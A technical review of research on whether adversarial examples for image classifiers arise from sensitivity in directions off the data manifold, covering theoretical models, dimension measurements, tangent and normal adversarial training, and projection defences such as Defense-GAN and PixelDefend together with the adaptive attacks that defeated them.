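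Researchers tested smaller initial weights in the first layer of a three-layer network. They used two datasets: points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST reduced to its top 32 principal components. With smaller initial weights, both unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data subspace needed larger perturbations to succeed. The perturbation size needed for attacks within the subspace hardly changed. This is good evidence of causation, because the experiment changed only the suspected cause and only the predicted attacks became harder.

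Unlike ordinary images, however, the reduced MNIST lies exactly in a flat subspace. For CIFAR-10, 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. The other 5% is enough to keep the proof from applying, since training changes the weights in any direction in which the data vary at all. On unmodified MNIST, the proof still applies to pixels that are black in every training image.

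The argument also depends on the architecture and the optimizer. It still holds for the first layer of a deeper fully connected network. But a convolutional network applies the same small filter all over the image, so a weight that multiplies an always-black pixel in one place multiplies a varying pixel in another, and training changes it. Adam, unlike plain gradient descent, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, which can move a step out of a subspace that isn't aligned with the coordinate axes.

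The proof in Melamed et al. works because a flat subspace has the same normal directions everywhere. They leave curved manifolds as an open problem. On a circle in the plane, for example, the direction that is normal at one point is tangent a quarter of the way round, so training on the whole circle adjusts the weights in both directions.

### Offsets that training learns

Haldar and colleagues propose that networks learn to use the normal directions. In their data model, inputs come in r clusters, each with a single label. An input in cluster q is

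x = Ms + ζ_q + ω

where s is a signal of k numbers and M places it in n-dimensional space without changing any distances. The offset ζ_q is random but the same for the whole cluster, with a variance of τ² per coordinate, and ω is a little noise. Each cluster therefore lies close to its own k-dimensional flat sheet, and the sheets are parallel.

The network again has two layers, but training adjusts both. Lyu and Li proved that the weights of such a network converge in direction to a solution of the conditions for a maximum margin. In that solution, every first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Haldar and colleagues split this sum into a part along the sheets, which they call authentic weights, and a perpendicular part, which they call volatile biases. The perpendicular part doesn't contain the signals Ms, only a weighted sum of cluster offsets and noise. It contributes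 nearly the same number to a unit for all the clean inputs in a cluster, much like a bias term, but an attacker can change that number.

The theorem gives sizes at which a perpendicular perturbation is enough to change the answer. With two equally common classes and τ² = k/n, about the largest offsets the assumptions allow, the sizes are proportional to

L2: √(k/r) · √(n/(n − k))

L-infinity: √(kn) · √(2 ln(2(n − k))) / (n − k)

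For k = 100, increasing the number of coordinates n from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the L2 size by only 5% but the L-infinity size by two thirds. As n grows further, the L2 size levels off, while the L-infinity size falls towards zero.

The two results describe the same perturbation. Its length hardly changes, but it is spread over more coordinates, so each coordinate changes less. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation predicts the same trend without referring to a manifold.

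The theorem also doesn't show that perpendicular attacks are easier than attacks along the sheets. In L2, its bounds for the two are similar. In L-infinity, the bound for attacks along the sheets stays constant as n grows, but it is an upper bound, so smaller attacks may also succeed. In the simulations, the L-infinity size of attacks along the sheets also fell towards zero. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to their choice of M, which spread the signal over all the coordinates.

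The proof's assumptions are also far from real images. They require 4.8 · √k · ln k to be at most k/21, which is true only when the intrinsic dimension k is above two million. The theorem is useful as a statement about growth rates, but support for it at realistic dimensions has to come from experiments.

The perpendicular perturbation is also an unusual example of leaving the manifold, because it points from one class towards the other. It adds the offsets of one class's clusters and subtracts those of the other's. It is normal to every sheet, but the sheets of the two classes lie at different heights along it. This height predicts the label on clean data, which makes it a useful feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. Any network trained on the same data could learn it, so these perturbations should transfer between networks, unlike those that exploit leftover weights.

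### Simulations, borders and resolution

To test the theorem, Haldar and colleagues trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on 1,000 points with k = 100, varied n, and measured how large PGD perturbations had to be to reduce accuracy to 10%. As n grew, the L2 size needed for perpendicular attacks fell and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. The tangent part of unrestricted attacks also shrank relative to the normal part. This is weak evidence of a growing bias toward normal directions, because the tangent share expected of a random perturbation also falls, from 10% at n = 1,000 to 1% at n = 10,000.

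They also fixed n at 2,000 and raised k, which made the networks more robust. But the cluster centres in this model have a typical length of √k, so raising k also moves the classes farther apart. A fairer test would keep the distance between the classes constant.

For MNIST, they added a grey border around every digit. A border three pixels wide increases the number of coordinates from 784 to 1,156 and leaves the distances between images unchanged. With wider borders, smaller L2 perturbations fooled a convolutional network, down to a limit. This is probably their best evidence on images, since the data stayed the same and a fixed L2 budget doesn't grow with the image. It supports an effect of input dimension more than it supports the proposed mechanism, because the border is identical in every image and contains no cluster offsets.

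They also trained ResNet18 networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. All reached about 99% accuracy, but the networks for larger images were more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks of up to 16/255. The last column below is calculated from the number of coordinates.

| Image width (pixels) | Coordinates | Intrinsic dimension (two nearest neighbours) | Longest L2 perturbation at 16/255 |
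|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 28.9 | 7.0 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 30.1 | 13.9 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 31.3 | 34.8 |

The intrinsic dimension hardly changes with resolution, so the gap between it and the input dimension grows as resolution increases. But the same L-infinity budget also allows a perturbation whose L2 norm is five times as large at the highest resolution as at the lowest. Comparing perturbations by L2 norm, scaled to the L2 norm of the images, would separate the two effects.

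### Does the effect of the initial weights vanish?

Haldar and colleagues object that the vulnerability found by Melamed et al. disappears when training converges. The converged weights are weighted sums of training inputs, so if all the data lie in one flat subspace, the weights lie there too and have no part perpendicular to it.

This is consistent with the proof that the perpendicular part never changes, because Lyu and Li's theorem concerns the *direction* of the weights. The trained part grows without limit while the perpendicular part stays the same size, so the perpendicular part's share of the whole shrinks to zero.

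The growth is slow. Once a network classifies every training point correctly with an output of at least q, the slope of the loss is around e^(−q), so the output grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. Since the leftover weights don't change, the perpendicular distance to the decision boundary grows at about the same rate. Doubling that distance means squaring the training time, so a network trained for 10,000 steps would need about 100 million. Melamed et al. similarly estimate that training effectively stops once the output is large enough.

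Haldar and colleagues accept that the initial weights matter in practice because real training is finite, but they don't consider them the main cause. In their simulations, starting from weights 100 times smaller, or adding weight decay, made the networks only slightly more robust. However, their simulated data contained cluster offsets and the data of Melamed et al. did not, so each group confirmed its mechanism on data built to have it. People routinely train image classifiers with weight decay, and the classifiers are still easy to fool unless they are also defended against attacks, so leftover initial weights are probably not the main problem for photographs.

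*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, weakens the claim that the dimension gap is the root cause. It starts from the observation that reducing the dimension of the data, for instance with PCA, does not make networks robust in practice, although it should if surplus dimensions were the whole problem.

Their new explanation counts low-variance directions as off-manifold and also relies on overlap between the classes. For example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so a classifier also needs a second feature, such as whether the animal has a beak, which varies much less. Gradient descent learns this feature slowly because the step size has to be small enough for the high-variance direction, where the loss curves steeply, and steps that small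 make little progress in the low-variance direction. The paper proves that the number of steps needed grows with the squared ratio of the two standard deviations, so a ratio of 100 means 10,000 times as many steps.

The loss is a weak warning sign, because it falls quickly to a level set by the overlap and only then slows down. The proofs cover only logistic regression and two-layer networks without ReLUs. Robust accuracy rose during very long training, which fits the theory, but it did not rise in networks with batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network. The paper suggests that these networks converge to a less robust solution.

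### How large a region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues measure the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold instead of the dimension of the data. They define the perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1 that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%.

To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and take small steps that raise the probability of the class until it passes 90%, resetting any pixel that leaves the range from 0 to 1. Repeating this a million times gives a cloud of points for each class. They estimate the cloud's dimension in two ways.

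The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λₙ of the cloud along its principal components:

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

The first measure gives 2 for variances of 1, 1 and 0, but 1.4 for variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, because most of the variation in the second case is in one direction. The second measure compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the share of points whose second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−d), so the two distances are nearly equal when d is large. Like other nearest-neighbour estimates, this one is then only a lower bound.

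They applied the method to an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet (with a threshold of 80%) and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The noise row is a calculation for a million images of pure uniform noise.

| | CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input coordinates | 3,072 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| Participation ratio, natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 | about 20 |
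| Participation ratio, perceptual manifold | about 3,060 | over 130,000 | over 135,000 |
| Participation ratio, pure noise | 3,063 | 131,000 | 131,000 |
| Nearest neighbours, natural images | about 20 | no estimate | about 45 |
| Nearest neighbours, perceptual manifold | at least 500 | no estimate | at least 3,450 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the difference "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that such a region fills most of the input space, so every image is close to it.

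The samples have almost exactly the same participation ratio as the noise they started from. For the nearest-neighbour measure, a rough calculation gives about 470 for CIFAR-sized noise and 3,500 for ImageNet-sized noise, also close to the results. The method found an image that the network confidently classifies as "cat" so near each noise image that moving there hardly changed the cloud of points. This is a striking property of the network, but it restates the fact that small perturbations fool it.

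The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio, which measures how evenly the sampled points spread out. It is not the dimension of a manifold. If a network's probabilities change continuously, any image with a probability above 90% has a small ball around it in which the probability is still above 90%. Every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has all n dimensions, including in robust networks. The participation ratio doesn't measure volume either, since the ten CIFAR-10 regions can't overlap and so can't each fill most of the space.

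The CLIP result needs particularly careful interpretation. CLIP has no fixed classes, so the region consists of images whose similarity to a text is at least 0.6. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 for a description such as "an image of a cat", so the region for that text leaves out most real pictures of cats. A string of random letters produced a region of about the same dimension as a meaningful description did.

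### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model a perceptual manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the input space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the n − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks. Each contributes 1/6, the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image in its own d directions.

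With n = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid. For a full-dimensional one with radii between 6 and 30, their simulation gives about 50. The formula gives 11 because it replaces the stretched ellipsoid with a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation allowed by the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The model reproduces the trend, but high dimension alone does not bring the region close enough for a perturbation within that budget to reach it.

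The main empirical test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its perceptual manifolds and the farther they were from random noise. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150, both still well above those of natural images. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends. For a few classes with the lowest dimensions, the samples looked like the right animal. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

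This correlation is partly built into the method. The method changes a noise image until the network classifies it as, say, a cat with high confidence, which is a targeted attack on that image. In a vulnerable network, a small change is enough, so the sample keeps nearly all the randomness of the noise. A robust network requires a much larger change, so the samples pick up more of the features it associates with cats and become more alike. Robustness would then lower the measured dimension even if dimension had no influence on robustness.

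The relationship is also uneven. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class, and the ratio for frogs, its highest-dimensional class, was almost the same as in the undefended network. Robustness can evidently improve a lot without much reduction in this measure. Training networks to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds and then attacking them would be a better test of cause and effect, but none of the 18 networks was trained with that goal.

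### Whether this is an off-manifold explanation

A perceptual manifold can be large for any kind of data, because its definition does not involve the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues say that their theory predicts off-manifold adversarial examples but isn't limited to them, and they cite the on-manifold errors reported by Stutz and colleagues as a reason to seek a broader explanation. The theory could also apply to the 500-dimensional spheres, which have only one normal direction.

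Both explanations can still be true. Poor extrapolation off the manifold may be why a network's confident regions extend so far from the data. The large perceptual manifold would then be a description of the result, not the cause. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of the perceptual manifold matched those of natural images hardly better than chance, so the confident regions don't seem to be thickened versions of the data manifold.

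If a region spreads equally in all directions, an attacker has no reason to prefer normal directions to tangent ones, so attacks should have roughly the share of each expected by chance. Haldar and colleagues' theory instead predicts that attacks on different networks should use the same particular set of normal directions, given by the cluster offsets. One could test this by training several networks on the same simulated clusters, with different initial weights, and checking whether attacks on them all use those directions.

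## Training on the tangent part, the normal part or both

If sensitivity in the normal directions causes adversarial examples, training a classifier to ignore those directions should make it robust with little loss of clean accuracy. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) explains why the loss should be small. If e(x) is any function that is zero everywhere on the data manifold, adding it to a classifier's output h(x) gives a new classifier, h + e, that matches h on every training and test image but may respond quite differently to attacks. Among all the classifiers that agree on the manifold, training could therefore pick one whose gradient has no normal part without losing accuracy.

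Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, reach the same conclusion from the training objective. One way to make a network f more robust is to add a penalty on its squared gradient, which splits into two terms:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖tangent part of ∇f‖² + λ‖normal part of ∇f‖²

Unlike the normal term, the tangent term conflicts with fitting the data, because the output has to change somewhere between classes.

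Both arguments assume that clean images lie exactly on the manifold. If images vary slightly in the normal directions, and this variation helps to identify the class, ignoring it will reduce accuracy. *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* suggests adversarial training against normal perturbations alone, but doesn't test this on images.

### Separate penalties for the two parts

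*Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* trains on tangent and normal perturbations separately. It aims to improve accuracy, not robustness, when only a few training images have labels. It builds on virtual adversarial training, a method that needs no labels. That method looks for the small perturbation r that most changes the network's class probabilities, then trains the network so that r changes them less.

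Let F(r) be the difference between the class probabilities at x and at x + r. F is smallest at r = 0, so its slope there is zero and the gradient gives no direction to follow. The method uses the curvature instead:

F(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The worst r of a given length points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration finds it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H. If H has eigenvalues 4 and 1, a vector with equal parts along the two eigenvectors has parts in the ratio 4 to 1 after one multiplication and 16 to 1 after two.

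To stay in the tangent space, the perturbation must have the form r = Jη, where J is the decoder's Jacobian and η is a change to the code. Each round of power iteration then has three steps:

v = JᵀHJη
μ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹v
η = μ/‖μ‖

The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ appears because the budget ε limits the distance moved in pixel space, not in code space. The algorithm computes each matrix product with two backward passes through the networks, without storing J or H, and replaces the matrix inverse with a few steps of an iterative equation solver. One round is usually enough. The tangent perturbation is then Jη, rescaled to length ε.

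The decoder comes from a VAE or a localised GAN. The generator of a localised GAN, G(x, z), takes the image x itself as an input. Training pushes G(x, 0) towards x and the columns of the Jacobian towards perpendicular unit vectors. The localised GAN therefore needs no encoder and ideally reconstructs each image exactly.

The normal perturbation should be perpendicular to every column of J, but enforcing that takes a lot of computation. The method instead penalizes overlap only with the tangent perturbation it has just found, by subtracting a multiple of the squared overlap from ½rᵀHr. On Fashion-MNIST, where the code has 128 numbers, the "normal" perturbation can therefore still have components along the other 127 tangent directions.

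The full loss is

supervised loss + α₁ · tangent term + α₂ · normal term + α₃ · entropy

The tangent and normal terms each average F, the change caused by the corresponding perturbation, over labelled and unlabelled images. The entropy term rewards confident predictions.

The table gives error rates on clean test images, with a VAE as the manifold. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Perturbations in training | Fashion-MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
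|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 27.69% | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Tangent only | 26.45% | 5.62% | 13.87% |
| "Normal" only | 27.83% | 4.05% | 15.91% |
| Both, separately | 23.35% | 3.80% | 12.06% |

Training on both parts gave the lowest error on all three datasets. Alone, the normal part reduced the error more on SVHN, while the tangent part reduced it more on the other two. The error also depended on how accurately the manifold was modelled. On two artificial rings with six labelled points, the method made no errors when it used the true circles, but had an error rate of 12.45% when it used an autoencoder.

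Nobody tested these networks against adversarial attacks, so the results don't measure robustness. Even with such attacks, the "normal only" row would be hard to interpret, because that perturbation avoids only one tangent direction.

### Training gradients back into the data subspace

Li and colleagues measured robustness. Their "gradient leaking" hypothesis is that most of a trained network's gradient lies in the normal space. They approximated the tangent space with the top d principal components of the whole dataset and calculated the share of the gradient's squared length in that subspace. For CIFAR-10, the top 300 components hold 96.85% of the images' variance and the top 800 hold 99.40%.

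They then changed the training images but not the test images. One version keeps only an image's top d components. Another also fills the next ten components with random noise, ten times as large as the natural variation, to make those directions useless for classification. The last column gives the average L2 size of the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to fool a DenseNet. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output.

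| Training | Clean error | Gradient in top 300 | Gradient in top 800 | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 4.0% | 27.3% | 0.090 |
| Top 800 components | 6.97% | 24.4% | 81.7% | 0.160 |
| Top 800, plus noise | 8.82% | 46.0% | 98.8% | 0.208 |
| Top 300 components | 11.71% | 71.3% | 97.3% | 0.256 |
| Top 300, plus noise | 16.53% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 0.308 |
| TRADES | 21.22% | 41.6% | 63.9% | 0.664 |

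Li and colleagues don't report the shares expected by chance, which are 9.8% (300/3,072) for the top 300 components and 26.0% (800/3,072) for the top 800. The top 300 hold less than half their chance share of the ordinary network's gradient. The 2,272 lowest-variance components hold almost exactly their chance share, so the gradient isn't concentrated there either. Components 301 to 800 hold 23.3%, against 16.3% by chance, which agrees with Mouton's finding that the middle components contribute most to adversarial perturbations.

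On ImageNet, by contrast, ordinary networks had 1.1% to 2.1% of their gradient in the top 400 components. With 150,528 coordinates, the share expected by chance is only 0.27%, so these low percentages do not by themselves show severe leaking.

The first step of the intervention supports the off-manifold hypothesis. Dropping everything beyond component 800 removes 0.6% of the variance and adds about one percentage point of error, but it makes the required perturbation 1.8 times as large. A linear classifier's distance to the boundary would grow by a similar factor, √(81.7/27.3) ≈ 1.7, if training had removed only the normal part of the gradient and left everything else unchanged.

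Going further raises the error rate much more. Using the top 300 components and noise puts 94% of the gradient in the chosen subspace but nearly triples the error rate. The missing components evidently contain information about the classes, as the non-robust features explanation would predict. Part of the increase in error may also come from testing on full images after training on reduced ones. A perturbation of 0.308 is still well below the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

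Fooling the TRADES network took perturbations more than twice as large, although over half of its gradient lies outside the top 300 components. By the same formula, the change in its gradient's direction explains at most a factor of about 3 of the total 7.4-fold gain. Most of its robustness must come from something other than aligning its gradient with the data.

Li and colleagues also tracked the gradient during training. Its share in the top components was lowest before training, highest after the first epoch, and then declined. If leftover initial weights were the main cause of leaking, the leaking should keep shrinking as the trained weights grow. The later decline suggests that networks learn to use low-variance directions because these help with classification.

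### Which sensitivity robust training removes first

Srinivas and colleagues studied how tangent and normal sensitivity change when the training method ignores the manifold. They did not train on either part separately.

They define off-manifold robustness as the mean squared change in the output under the normal part of random noise, divided by the mean squared change under the whole noise. For small noise u, the output changes by about ∇f · u, so the ratio is approximately the normal part's share of the gradient's squared length. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, this share would be about 96% for CIFAR-10 with k = 128.

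They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. They took the tangent space from an autoencoder and measured how much the output changed under tangent and normal noise of a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, this compares a typical tangent direction with a typical normal one.

- With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to normal noise than to tangent noise.
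- As the training became stronger, normal sensitivity fell while tangent sensitivity stayed about the same.
- With very strong training, tangent sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

This is some of the best evidence that normal directions are individually more dangerous than tangent ones on CIFAR-10, and that robustness to them is easy to achieve. It fits the argument from the gradient penalty almost exactly. But the experiments measured how much random noise changes the output, not how often attacks cause errors. An attacker uses the worst direction, and a network can be very sensitive to that direction even if its average sensitivity is low.

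Srinivas and colleagues ran the study mainly to explain why a robust network's gradient often outlines the object, while an ordinary network's looks like noise. They compared the gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more probable. The two were most similar at intermediate strengths, where the networks were robust to normal noise but still accurate.

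They argue that readable gradients lie along the part of the manifold that matters for the label. To check this, they added a meaningless letter "A" to MNIST digits. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

### Adding latent attacks to pixel attacks

Lin and colleagues target the tangent part with dual manifold adversarial training, which sums two losses for each image, one under the worst pixel perturbation and one under the worst change to the image's StyleGAN code.

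They used StyleGAN versions of 69,480 ImageNet photographs for training and 7,200 for testing. To make each version, they searched StyleGAN's intermediate "style" space, which is less curved than its input space, for an output that matched the photograph. They judged the match by combining pixel differences with a neural network's measure of visual similarity.

Training on only tangent or only normal attacks gave little protection against the other kind. The results for attacks that none of the networks had trained on are more interesting.

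| Test | Pixel training | Latent training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of three L-infinity attacks | 38.80% | 0.10% | 36.66% |
| L2 attack | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% |
| L1 attack | 21.21% | 14.67% | 29.68% |
| Adversarial fog | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% |
| Adversarial snow | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% |

(Only the first row uses the kind of attack in the pixel training.)

Adding latent attacks to training improved accuracy against every unfamiliar attack in the table but slightly reduced it against the familiar one. The gains carried over to the original photographs, where accuracy under fog rose from 23.28% to 36.25%.

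Surprisingly, adding latent training to pixel training gained nine points against the L2 attack, even though latent training alone barely helped. One possible reason is that the combined method trains on two attacked versions of each image instead of one. Pixel training with two different attacks per image would have been a useful control. The experiment also has no normal-only training, because its pixel attacks can move in any direction.

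### Attacking only the images with large tangent parts

Yi and colleagues designed TART to recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. They argue that perturbations with large normal parts distort the decision boundary too much. TART therefore attacks every image in a batch and measures the length of each perturbation's tangent part. It then trains on the attacked versions of the half with the longest tangent parts and the clean versions of the rest.

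On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, replacing standard adversarial training with TART raised clean accuracy from 81.53% to 83.47% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.89% to 36.58%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raised clean accuracy from 49.94% to 53.19% but left robust accuracy about the same (25.34% and 25.11%). Training with TART took 1.24 times as long. The robust accuracies are low partly because Yi and colleagues stored each image's tangent space in advance, so they couldn't crop or flip the images during training.

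TART trains on half as many attacked images as the standard method, which would probably raise clean accuracy whichever half was attacked. The CIFAR-10 experiments don't include a control that attacks a random half. Attacking the top 75% of images instead of half gave 82.14% clean and 36.79% robust accuracy, so at least some of the gain depends on how many images stay clean.

As a control on artificial data, Yi and colleagues placed a hemisphere in 100, 200 or 400 dimensions and compared TART with a reversed version that attacks the images with the *smallest* tangent parts. TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in all 18 settings, though some differences were tiny. In one setting with 400 dimensions, robust accuracy was 74.5% for TART and 60.6% for the reversed version.

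This is some evidence against the off-manifold hypothesis, since training on the most normal perturbations gave less robustness. But TART only selects images and doesn't change the direction of their perturbations. On CIFAR-10, perturbations for an ordinary network averaged 74 degrees from the tangent space, so even the selected ones are mostly normal. Images whose perturbations have a large tangent part may also be closer to a true class boundary, where training on an attack is more useful.

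The theoretical justification is weak. It bounds the difference between clean and adversarial error by four times the total variation distance between clean and attacked images. That distance is 1, its maximum, whenever the two sets of images don't overlap, however small the perturbations are. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because error rates can't differ by more than 1.

In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) penalise adversarial examples during training for moving away from the manifold of the image's class. They define this manifold in the network's last hidden layer, not in pixel space, and use datasets in which some classes have 100 times as many images as others. On CIFAR-100, the penalty alone raised overall accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.9% to 27.6%, and accuracy on the rarest classes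 from 12.1% to 15.8%.

The "manifold" may be little more than a point, however. Xian and colleagues train a generator for each class to match the features of real images from random codes that have no connection to those images. With the squared-error loss they state, the best generator returns the class average for every code. The penalty would then only keep attacked images close to the centre of their class.

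### Has anyone isolated the normal part?

The studies also differ in how hard they attacked their networks.

| Study | Strongest test of robustness | Control for the choice of directions or images |
|---|---|---|
| *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization* | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner's attack, 50-step PGD | None |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Random noise | Equal-sized tangent and normal noise |
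| Lin and colleagues | 50-step PGD and a momentum-based attack | None |
| Yi and colleagues | AutoAttack | Reversed selection, on artificial data only |
| Xian and colleagues | AutoAttack | None |

None of them designed a new attack to exploit the weaknesses of a specific defence. This matters less than usual, because each method produces an ordinary network with no extra component to get around. The main concern is Li and colleagues' best defence, which combines the reduced training images with a different loss function. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 43.9% to 29.2% when PGD took 50 steps instead of 10, while that of a standard adversarially trained network fell only from 50.5% to 48.9%. Because the extra steps lowered the defence's accuracy so much, the 50-step attack probably still missed some errors.

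No result isolates the normal part as the cause, because nobody has trained an image classifier on strictly normal perturbations and then attacked it without restriction. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) includes the kind of control such an experiment needs, but its subspace is computed from the network instead of the data. Removing the part of each perturbation in that subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the part in a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. Training against the computed subspace matched 40-step adversarial training for very small budgets but fell behind for larger ones.

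The equivalent experiment for the data manifold would compare adversarial training that excludes the 128 tangent directions from attacks with adversarial training that excludes 128 random directions. The two would hardly differ early in training, since ordinary attacks are over 90% normal. The difference should appear later, once the network has lost most of its sensitivity to normal perturbations and unrestricted attacks shift towards tangent directions. If Srinivas and colleagues are right, greater robustness then begins to reduce accuracy, and the network trained without tangent attacks should avoid that loss.

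## Defences that project inputs back onto a learned manifold

A defender can remove the normal part of a perturbation without retraining the classifier, by replacing each input with the nearest output of a generative model before classification. Where the model's outputs form a nearly flat surface, this orthogonal projection keeps only the tangent part. If the normal part causes the misclassification, the classifier should then predict the correct label.

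A successful defence would be stronger evidence for the off-manifold hypothesis if the attacker knew about the projection. Projecting onto a 128-dimensional surface shortens even a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image to about a fifth of its length, so it should undo many attacks designed against the classifier alone, whether or not normal directions are especially dangerous. An attacker who knows about the projection can put the whole perturbation budget into tangent directions. If the classifier withstands that too, it probably makes few errors on the learned surface within that distance of the input, as the hypothesis predicts for the true manifold.

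### Searching a GAN for the nearest image

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained a GAN on clean images. For each input, they searched for the GAN's nearest output by taking 200 gradient steps from each of ten random codes, then gave the classifier the closest one they found instead of the input.

In a test of four MNIST classifiers against three attacks, the defended classifiers labelled 91.6% to 98.9% of attacked digits correctly, while the undefended ones labelled 1.7% to 33.1% correctly.

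A longer search for the generator's nearest output helped on clean digits, but beyond a certain length it reduced accuracy on attacked ones. Samangouei and colleagues explain that the generator then starts to reproduce some of the adversarial noise. It could not reproduce a purely normal perturbation, so part of the perturbation must have been tangent to the generator's surface. Stopping the search early therefore provided some of the protection.

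### Moving images towards higher probability

*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) uses PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it in reading order. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. PixelCNN has no latent codes and does not represent the manifold as a surface.

They first checked whether attacked images are improbable under PixelCNN. If T of the N training images are no more probable than the input, the input's p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). Attacked CIFAR-10 images tended to have low p-values, but so did images with random noise of up to 8/255, and an ordinary network still classified 87% of those noisy images correctly. DeepFool cut the network's accuracy to 6% and Carlini and Wagner's attack cut it to 0%, yet PixelCNN detected both attacks less easily than the noise. Low probability seems to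 correlate more with the size of a perturbation than with how much it reduces accuracy.

PixelDefend purifies an image by going through it in reading order and changing each value to the most probable one within 16 steps of the original. The result is a more probable image nearby, though not necessarily the nearest natural one. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The filter in the second row reduces the number of colours and smooths the image without using a model of what images look like.

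| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | Iterated gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple filter | 84% | 75% | 78% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 80% | 78% | 46% |
| PixelDefend and adversarial training | 88% | 85% | 84% | 69% |

The filter did almost as well as PixelDefend against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, so recovery from those attacks provides little evidence about the manifold. Results on the iterated attack are more informative. PixelDefend clearly beat the filter against it, but its accuracy was still 39 points lower than on clean images, even though the attack did not account for the purification.

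### Attacks on the complete defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, designed attacks that account for the projection. These attacks reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, and combining it with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017, revised 2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, later reduced that to 3%, or 5% with the original search settings.

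The budget for the Defense-GAN attacks allows an L2 length of about 4, which is large for MNIST. This budget is not unfair, since the single-step attacks in the original paper could reach 8.4 (0.3 × 28). But a change of length 4 along a generator's surface can alter the digit itself, so some of the remaining errors may be images whose true class changed.

These defences failed for three different reasons, and only one of them bears directly on the off-manifold hypothesis.

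Athalye and colleagues searched the GAN's latent codes for outputs that were close to a test digit but misclassified. The search always succeeded, at an average L2 distance of 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an ordinary attack on the undefended classifier. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged because they already lie on the GAN's manifold, so Defense-GAN's accuracy against this attack would be 0%.

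The ratio of the two distances, 1.46, is surprisingly low. For a linear classifier with random weights, confining the attack to 100 of the 784 dimensions would multiply the distance by 2.8. A ratio of 1.46 would need about 370 dimensions, more than twice the highest estimate for MNIST. The confined attack's distance even includes the gap between the real digit and the GAN's surface. The classifier therefore looks more sensitive to tangent directions on this surface than chance would predict.

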